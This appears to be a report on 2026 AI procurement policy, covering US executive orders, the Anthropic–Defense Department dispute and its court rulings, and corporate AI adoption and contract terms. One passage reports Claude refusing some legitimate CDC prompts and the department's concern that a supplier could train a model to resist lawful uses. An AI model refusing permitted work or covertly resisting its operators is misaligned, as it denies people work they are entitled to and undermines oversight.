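The 30-day period resulted from bargaining. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. The delay followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

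Since no developer has to take part, the scheme is not a safety term, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. The scheme could still give military testers time with a model before Hegseth's 30-day clock starts, but only if agencies share the access and the results with them.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to adoption and to obtain advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires testing, and systems that are reliable and controllable (people can monitor and correct them). Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and the plan for computing facilities should include a test range for national security AI.

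The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval requirement helps a buyer who wants to test updates before installing them. Under the ban on disabling a system, the power to withdraw it passes from the supplier to the government.

Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not mention usage restrictions, but an official could argue that such a restriction in a contract gives a company the power to "prevent use",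 so a supplier has reason to take the broader reading seriously.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises responsible use and clear accountability under the memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The testing duties are orders from the president, so they are more than lip service, but nobody outside the government can enforce them in court. Trump also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had prohibited some national security uses of AI and set minimum precautions for high-impact ones.

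### Autonomous weapons and Congress

The memorandum gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The directive's wording determines which weapons need special review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A narrower definition would exempt some weapons from review without anyone waiving a test.

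On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders will develop a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In a letter of 19 October they promised to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Paying for results is better than paying for log-ins, because a useless drone should lose its funding, but a system that proves itself in combat has to be put into use before there is evidence that it works there.

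The department became stricter about AI-written software in the same period. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that has, since 8 September, required a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to code that affects security or safety. AI services approved for writing proprietary software must also let designated authorities audit their use. The department's technology office praised AI's speed in the same instruction, so it saw no contradiction between fast adoption and human review.

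In October the Pentagon sent acquisition leaders a memo adding contract language on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Suppliers may have to disclose their evaluations and safeguards, and they must answer a complaint about a model's output within 15 business days, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The purpose is political neutrality, but safety testers could use much of what suppliers disclose.

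Congress could make such requirements harder to waive by putting them into law. Annett and Giordano report that both armed services committees, in their versions of the 2026 defence act, wanted the department to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams to assess its models. A Senate committee later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 bill, the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for strong protections for safety and legal compliance in the final act.

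Some testing provisions do not make testing more independent. Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give it authority over operational testing. The people responsible for fielding the systems would also help judge whether they work, much as the armed services once chaired the reviews of their own nuclear weapons.

By mid-November the bill had not passed. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they had promised to scrutinize the department's contracting closely.

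### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments set deadlines for adoption. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for the armed forces to sign contracts for readily available commercial technology within three months and to spend at least a tenth of their equipment budget on novel technology each year. Tests can continue after signing, but three months leaves little time to agree on audits or withdrawal.

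The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and requires project teams to assess ethical and safety risks. Each organisation therefore has someone whose job includes questioning rushed decisions. However, the ministry can change these rules on its own, just as the US Department of Defense can change Directive 3000.09.

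In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders with intelligence and targeting. NATO announced that the purchase had taken only six months from the first statement of requirements, and planned to start using the system within 30 days. Its 2021 principles for AI include "governability", which covers the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles bind a supplier only if they are written into the contract, and NATO's announcement did not include the contract's terms on testing or withdrawal.

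China has set the most ambitious targets. In August 2025 its State Council, the national cabinet, called for the use of AI agents and other new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But since 2023 China has also required companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment mostly covers political content, and the rule does not apply to military purchases. Still, it shows that a government can demand rapid adoption while controlling what reaches the public.

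### Did anyone skip the tests?

Orders and contracts are good evidence of what officials wanted and rewarded, but they cannot show whether a particular office cut a test short, because an official may ignore a deadline or meet it by working faster. Contracts are also hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) is based on the military's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue to get.

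Audits provide more direct evidence, though the most relevant one predates the January memorandum. In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, although many of its offices were already buying it. Some weak contracts may therefore have resulted from inexperience rather than a race.

The department has also reduced its capacity to test. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying it duplicated other work. The smaller office will have less time for each system if the number of AI projects grows as Hegseth intends, though it can still do every test the law requires if it drops only duplicate work.

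The most useful evidence would be a list of the requirements the Barrier Removal Board waived, with the test results and later faults of each system. This would show whether the board mostly removed pointless paperwork or checks that would have caught a problem.

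## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic's lawsuits in its dispute with the Defense Department put months of emails, draft clauses and internal memoranda on the public record, although negotiations over military AI contracts usually stay private. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events, most of which are undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic, the supplier, wanted the safety terms, and the department, as the buyer, already relied on its product.

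### From cleared supplier to security risk

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic announced it would supply it to them through Palantir, which builds data systems for the armed forces. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

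At first the department did not treat these bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later court petition dates this demand to September 2025. That date is about four months before Hegseth made such a clause standard. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

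Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government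 compel companies to supply what it needs for defence.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

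He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The department's case

The department argues that a supplier could fail a commander who depends on its product in the middle of an operation. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it thought someone had crossed one of its "redlines". He also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander with two minutes to respond to an attack would not have time to wait for the company to answer.

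Government lawyers later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model already in use. Their better argument was that a supplier who disapproves of certain uses could train the next version to resist them, and the department might not notice because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. A model can also refuse a legitimate request even when its supplier has no bad intent. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem, and there may be no time for such a fix in combat.

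The department also said it had lost trust in Anthropic after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of something essential to the military keeps control over lawful uses of it.

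This is a strong reason not to give a supplier any part in approving operations. It is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, because every large language model is hard to inspect, any supplier could train one badly, and the department conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. It is no reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude, as Trump's order did.

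### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument was that Claude was not good enough for the two banned uses. Amodei said in his emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be grave. On surveillance, he said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Restricting Claude to lawful uses therefore gives little protection where the law does not yet cover what AI can do.

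Anthropic also said that it could not interfere with an operation even if it wanted to. Its staff testified that a deployed Claude model does not change, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the two bans, so they were only promises in a contract.

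Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If the department objected only to the contract, it could have ended the contract and bought from another company, which Anthropic agreed it had the right to do.

Lin treated the technical evidence as undisputed because the government did not rebut it. But the evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, and it does not fully answer the concern about training, since the alteration would happen before deployment. The department's protection against that is its own testing, which is good at finding refusals that testers expect but less good at finding others. Both sides were in effect arguing from Claude's unpredictability, Anthropic against leaving it in charge of killing and the department against accepting it from a supplier it distrusted.

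The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose. If so, the bans would have barely limited what the department did in the near term. The dispute was mostly over the right to decide about uses that nobody had planned yet, which is the residual right in the bargaining models.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because the department had acted under two laws, and challenges under one of them must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explained. The courts in the two cases reached opposite results.

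| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest kind of interference covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
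| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that the narrower law targets covert sabotage, which does not include a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had written the assessment while negotiating the contract. The department conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

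Lin doubted that the department believed its own explanation. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat, and Michael called a deal "very close" the day after the designation. From April on, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of the law, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges based this on the effect on the product, not Anthropic's motive. They accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and found that he had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy. They treated the department's failure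 to follow the required steps beforehand as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, must mean something hostile or deceptive, and warned that the majority would let the government label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which reverses her position.)

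The different statutes explain why the courts could disagree about what counts as a risk, but not why one court saw retaliation and the other a contract dispute. The second disagreement affects how much the case has to do with safety bargaining. If Katsas is right, the department punished a supplier for holding out for a safety term. If Lin is right, the department might have quietly made a deal over that term had Amodei kept silent.

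Both judgments remain in force. Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the narrower law, but the department can exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work under the broader law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

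The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many to predict from, and full appeals courts grant few such requests.

The answer will affect suppliers who have no dispute with the department. The National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, a software company could count as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. A supplier who asks for a usage restriction could then be labelled a supply-chain risk as well as lose the sale.

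### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The clauses it published allow the department to use its models "for all lawful purposes". They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit would shrink if the department relaxed its policy, while Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same.

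The two companies ended up closer on surveillance. The first text of OpenAI's agreement relied mainly on existing law. After public criticism, Altman conceded that the company had rushed, and within days the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The ban also covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies, one of the legal gaps that worried Amodei. However, because of the word "intentionally", it does not cover information that a system gathers about Americans by accident.

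In a message to employees that reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department "safety theater". He had an interest in criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but Tillipman, who had no such interest, also doubted that OpenAI's limits were enforceable. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also relies on its own screening software and engineers.

The other suppliers were more accommodating. News reports in February said xAI had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google's agreement discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. In May, Microsoft and other companies agreed to supply classified networks for lawful operational use.

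None of these suppliers is known to have obtained a ban as firm as either of Anthropic's two. Several obtained wording on the same two subjects, but it left the final decision to the department's own officials, which may have made it easier for the department to grant.

### Who depended on whom

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was true for office work, since GenAI.mil already offered Gemini. It was less true for secret operations, where soldiers and analysts had built their work around Claude because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on classified networks.

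How quickly agencies stopped using Claude is a rough measure of how hard it was to replace. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. These agencies mostly seem to have lost a general-purpose assistant. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days, and Mondaq gives its final deadline as 30 September, about a month after that period would have ended. Toh and Mullins were still unsure about a replacement in late October. Some of that delay may be due to Lin's injunction, which suspended the removal order in March.

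Anthropic depended much less on the department. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported when it raised new funds in February 2026. Anthropic also earned money from defence contractors who used Claude, but its business did not depend on either source. On these figures, the bargaining models would predict that Anthropic could hold out for its two bans, because it had so little to lose by refusing.

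Anthropic estimated that if the threatened designation and the government's other measures all took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking a judge for protection. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the FDA.

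Suppose the agreement was worth its full $200 million to Anthropic, the government's measures would cost it another $2 billion if upheld, and Anthropic saw a 50% chance that the courts would block them. Refusing would then cost it $1.2 billion on average, six times the value of the agreement. Anthropic refused anyway, perhaps because it cared a great deal about the bans, expected to win in court, or thought that conceding would drive away staff and customers who had chosen it for its caution.

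Anthropic did not suffer the worst possible harm. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Judge Lin gave little weight to this kind of evidence because her injunction had protected Anthropic from the full effect of the government's actions for most of that time.

### What a state can add

In most bargaining models, each party's outside option (what it gets without a deal) is fixed. A hospital that quarrels with a supplier can buy elsewhere, but it cannot order other hospitals to boycott the supplier. The US government tried something like such a boycott when Hegseth told its contractors to drop Anthropic, which made refusal worse for the company without offering it anything more for agreeing.

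Unlike the other threat, the Defense Production Act would have taken away Anthropic's option to leave. Lin saw the two threats as contradictory, since a company can hardly be both essential and dangerous. They do conflict as legal findings, but they were complementary as bargaining tactics, because the Act suited a department that could not manage without Claude and the other threat suited one that could.

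Coercion also affects suppliers outside the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A developer that saw the dispute might now drop a usage restriction before anyone asks it to. However, the publicity may also have helped OpenAI get its stricter surveillance clause, since the department had reason to show that it could agree on limits with a developer.

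The threats also hurt the department. It lost a product that its secretary admired, and suppliers may charge more or withhold their best models if they think a disagreement could lead to a boycott. The courts also limited what the government could do. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March stopped the government-wide ban within a month, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over military technology "during an active military conflict", as the United States was then at war with Iran.

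### Whom early adoption helped

The department accepted the two bans when it adopted Claude and tried to remove them later, so the case is a poor example of a buyer who puts off safety terms and then cannot get them. It is a better test of the claim that a buyer's dependence strengthens the supplier, including a supplier who wants restrictions.

The evidence on that claim is mixed. Michael was still exchanging drafts after the designation, as one would expect from a buyer who badly needed the product. But the theory also implies that a dependent buyer will accept restrictions it would once have rejected. The department instead accepted the bans when Claude was new and objected after its people had come to rely on it.

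A likely reason is that dependence made Anthropic's restrictions matter more to the department, even as it made Claude harder to give up. A ban on autonomous weapons hardly matters to an office that uses Claude to summarise documents, but it matters more once the model helps to run operations, because officials then worry about what the supplier might forbid next. Rival models were also improving, so the department could hope to replace Claude within months.

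Early adoption therefore seems to have given Anthropic a temporary advantage. It prolonged the negotiations but did not save the bans, because the department could punish a refusal and buy from competitors that asked for fewer restrictions. If the department had waited until 2026 to choose a supplier, it would probably have bought from those competitors immediately. The bans would still have failed, but with less disruption and no lawsuit.

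Competition among suppliers probably did more than the date of adoption to weaken the two restrictions. If OpenAI, xAI and Google had all insisted on the same restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, build its own model or coerce the whole industry. But each developer could expect to gain the business that another lost, the same incentive that leads competitors in the race models to cut safety.

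### How far one dispute can generalise

Anthropic is an unusual supplier because its founders set it up to make AI safer, its chief executive writes public essays about the dangers, and it could afford to lose the contract. A small company that earned most of its income from the armed forces would probably have signed and so would not appear in any court record. Resistance by suppliers therefore looks more common in court cases than it is.

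The politics were also unusual. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". An administration with a different view of the company might have made the same demand and quietly changed supplier when refused. The war makes it even harder to tell how the department would behave in peacetime, because commanders urgently needed reliable tools and judges had a reason to defer to the military.

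The dispute is also hard to attribute to a race, since Hegseth might have made the same demand without a rival. Testing this would require comparable disputes in which the buyer was under less pressure to hurry, such as a negotiation over the same two bans between a developer and a government with no war or deadline.

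## Why companies adopt AI before its safety terms are settled

The Defense Department could threaten Anthropic with a boycott over two clauses. A company that subscribes to a chatbot has no such power and usually accepts the supplier's published terms.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, asking whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share that had at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By the end of July 2026, the share was 22%, according to Tran (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. Only about a tenth of the businesses in the sample replied last winter, though that still produced about 117,000 responses (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

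Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. The reported share then jumped from about 10% to 20% without a matching increase in actual use (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*).

Large companies have moved faster, especially with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling agents (extending them beyond pilot projects), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its 1,719 respondents answered for their employers, so these figures are rougher than the Census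 Bureau's.

Much of this use is light. British firms that use AI have 1.6 AI tools on average, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*. In MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, only 6% of the AI users surveyed at small American businesses said they used AI to automate work with minimal human involvement. So AI-managed systems are probably a small part of what companies, or at least small ones, have adopted so far.

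### Adoption without reported profits

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had increased their company's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

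Companies may be adopting AI for profits they expect later. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that profitability follows a "J-curve", dipping before it rises, among large American companies that have built AI deeply into their business. Workers may also benefit before company accounts show it, since 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Or companies may be copying one another. The unchanged 37% is consistent with all three explanations.

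Many companies that adopt AI have not yet profited from it. They would lose little by giving it up, so they should be able to refuse bad terms. They may still accept such terms if they expect large profits soon or fear what a rival will do with the same tool.

### Imitation when nobody knows the returns

DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field become alike partly because they copy others when they are unsure what works. The other causes they identified were pressure from governments or powerful partners, and the shared norms of a profession. These pressures can conflict. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) gives the example of a company that is legally required to keep traceable records, while its industry's leaders use AI audit tools that are efficient but opaque.

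Abrahamson and Rosenkopf modelled imitation mathematically in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993). In a simplified version, a company adopts an innovation if

I + A × P > 0.

Here, I is the company's own estimate of what it would gain, P is the share of companies that have already adopted, and A measures how ambiguous the returns are. A company that is sure of its own estimate has a low A and gives little weight to what other companies do.

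Suppose one company out of ten expects to gain 5 from a tool, and the others expect to lose 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 85. If A is 100, the first company's adoption adds 10 to every other company's assessment, so the second adopts too. Two adopters add 20, so the third adopts, and eventually all ten do, although nine of them initially expected a loss. If A is 40, the first adopter adds only 4 and nobody follows.

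Abrahamson and Rosenkopf describe two fears that can drive such a bandwagon. Companies may fear looking out of place among so many adopters, or being outperformed by them. They can feel the first fear even if the innovation does not work or is not in use. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), a conceptual paper without new data, argues that investors and business partners expect companies to show that they use AI, so some claim AI capabilities they have not put into practice. Competitors may then adopt AI to match companies that are not using it as they claim.

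A company that relies on other buyers' judgement may not learn enough about a product to know which safety terms to ask for, but it can copy those buyers' contracts. If a few large buyers get access for auditors and their lawyers talk about it, other companies could copy that term.

### Do executives follow their competitors?

Executives mostly give other reasons for adopting AI. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, analyse an official survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. Around 70% of the firms used some AI in December 2025, though only 7% called their use significant. Their main reason, across countries, sectors and firm sizes, was to improve business processes. In small American businesses, MHL News reports, 19% of workers said employees experimenting on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited management.

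People may not recognise or admit that they are imitating others, so an experiment within the euro-area survey is more informative. Researchers told randomly selected firms how much their domestic competitors had already invested in AI. About 80% of firms had underestimated the share of similar competitors that were investing, and the average underestimate was 18 percentage points. Firms that received the information raised their forecasts of competitors' future adoption by roughly 4 points and their own planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 points.

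This is the best evidence that news of competitors' adoption makes companies want to adopt, although it measures plans rather than purchases. It does not show whether companies fear losing customers or infer that a tool rivals keep buying probably works. It also suggests that companies do not generally exaggerate the race, since most underestimated how many rivals had invested.

Interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) describe feeling stressed when competitors show off AI projects, and being asked by investors and advisers what their own company is doing. *Study*, a poll of over 1,000 managers by the technology website Tech.co, reports that 58% of businesses using AI started because of pressure from competitors. But the poll asked where the pressure to adopt AI was coming from, which assumes there was some.

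### A company that set out to double its output

Managers can create adoption pressure inside a company by setting targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months. The officer measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before merging.

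The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company roughly reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. The code changes also became larger, so the engineers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

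Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before because there were many more to review. But the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from about a ninth to nearly a third, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

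He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse and don't capture security incidents or code that will be hard to maintain, so they could have missed a slower decline.

No contract or law is known to have required human review at this company, so it was an internal habit rather than a safety term and was easy to relax. The target measured how many changes were merged, not how carefully anyone had read them, much as the Defense Department's usage figures do not count negotiated safeguards. The study cannot isolate the effect of the order because the whole company received it on the same day and developers chose when to start using AI. A company with the same tools but no target might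 also have run short of reviewers.

### What supply contracts promise

A supplier's contract usually limits its liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a company pays $12,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent mistakenly wipes the company's order records, causing a $400,000 loss. Under such a cap, the company can recover at most $12,000. A warranty, which is a promise about how the product will perform, adds little protection if the same cap applies to it.

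One-sided contract terms are much older than the AI boom. In a 2008 study of 647 software licences, the legal scholar Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found little evidence that sellers with few competitors imposed worse terms than sellers with many. One-sided terms in an AI contract are therefore not by themselves evidence of a race.

In early 2023 Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the standard terms of a small sample of generative AI companies. They concluded that the companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines, even though their products generate the content. That position tends to leave users responsible for what a system produces.

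Some terms then improved while adoption was spreading. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered certain business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against copyright claims over the models' output and cover the resulting losses. Suppliers were competing for business customers who were nervous about lawsuits, so in this case competition shifted liability towards the supplier. But a copyright indemnity would not cover the losses of the company whose agent wiped its records.

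Audit rights and notice of changes depend more on who is buying. For *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), a study of computing services rented over the internet, Hon, Millard and Walden interviewed people at more than 20 organisations. Buyers most often negotiated over liability, security, exit and the supplier's freedom to change the service, and large or regulated customers were the most likely to get what they asked for. For an AI supplier, changing the service can mean replacing the model. Notice of a replacement helps only if the buyer keeps track of which model its staff use. The logs that He and colleagues analysed did not record which model was used, although three major models came out during their study.

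Small buyers rarely negotiate. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that small companies' AI spending goes mainly on items such as software subscriptions, while large companies also pay to adapt AI tools to their needs. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, about 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. Owners without such a policy are unlikely to have asked a supplier for audit rights.

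This difference in size makes it hard to tell whether haste causes weak terms, even with a good sample of contracts. Suppose half of large buyers and a tenth of small ones obtain audit rights, however long they take to sign. If 80 out of 100 hurried buyers are small, but only 20 out of 100 patient ones are, then 18% of the hurried buyers will have audit rights, compared with 42% of the patient ones. Haste would appear to reduce buyers' chances of getting audit rights, even though it made no difference. The adoption surveys cover how fast companies adopt AI and why, but not what terms they agreed to.

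### Insurers and regulators

A company that cannot recover a loss from its supplier may turn to its insurer. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover claims against directors and claims over professional mistakes. These exclusions are optional, and a few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI failures.

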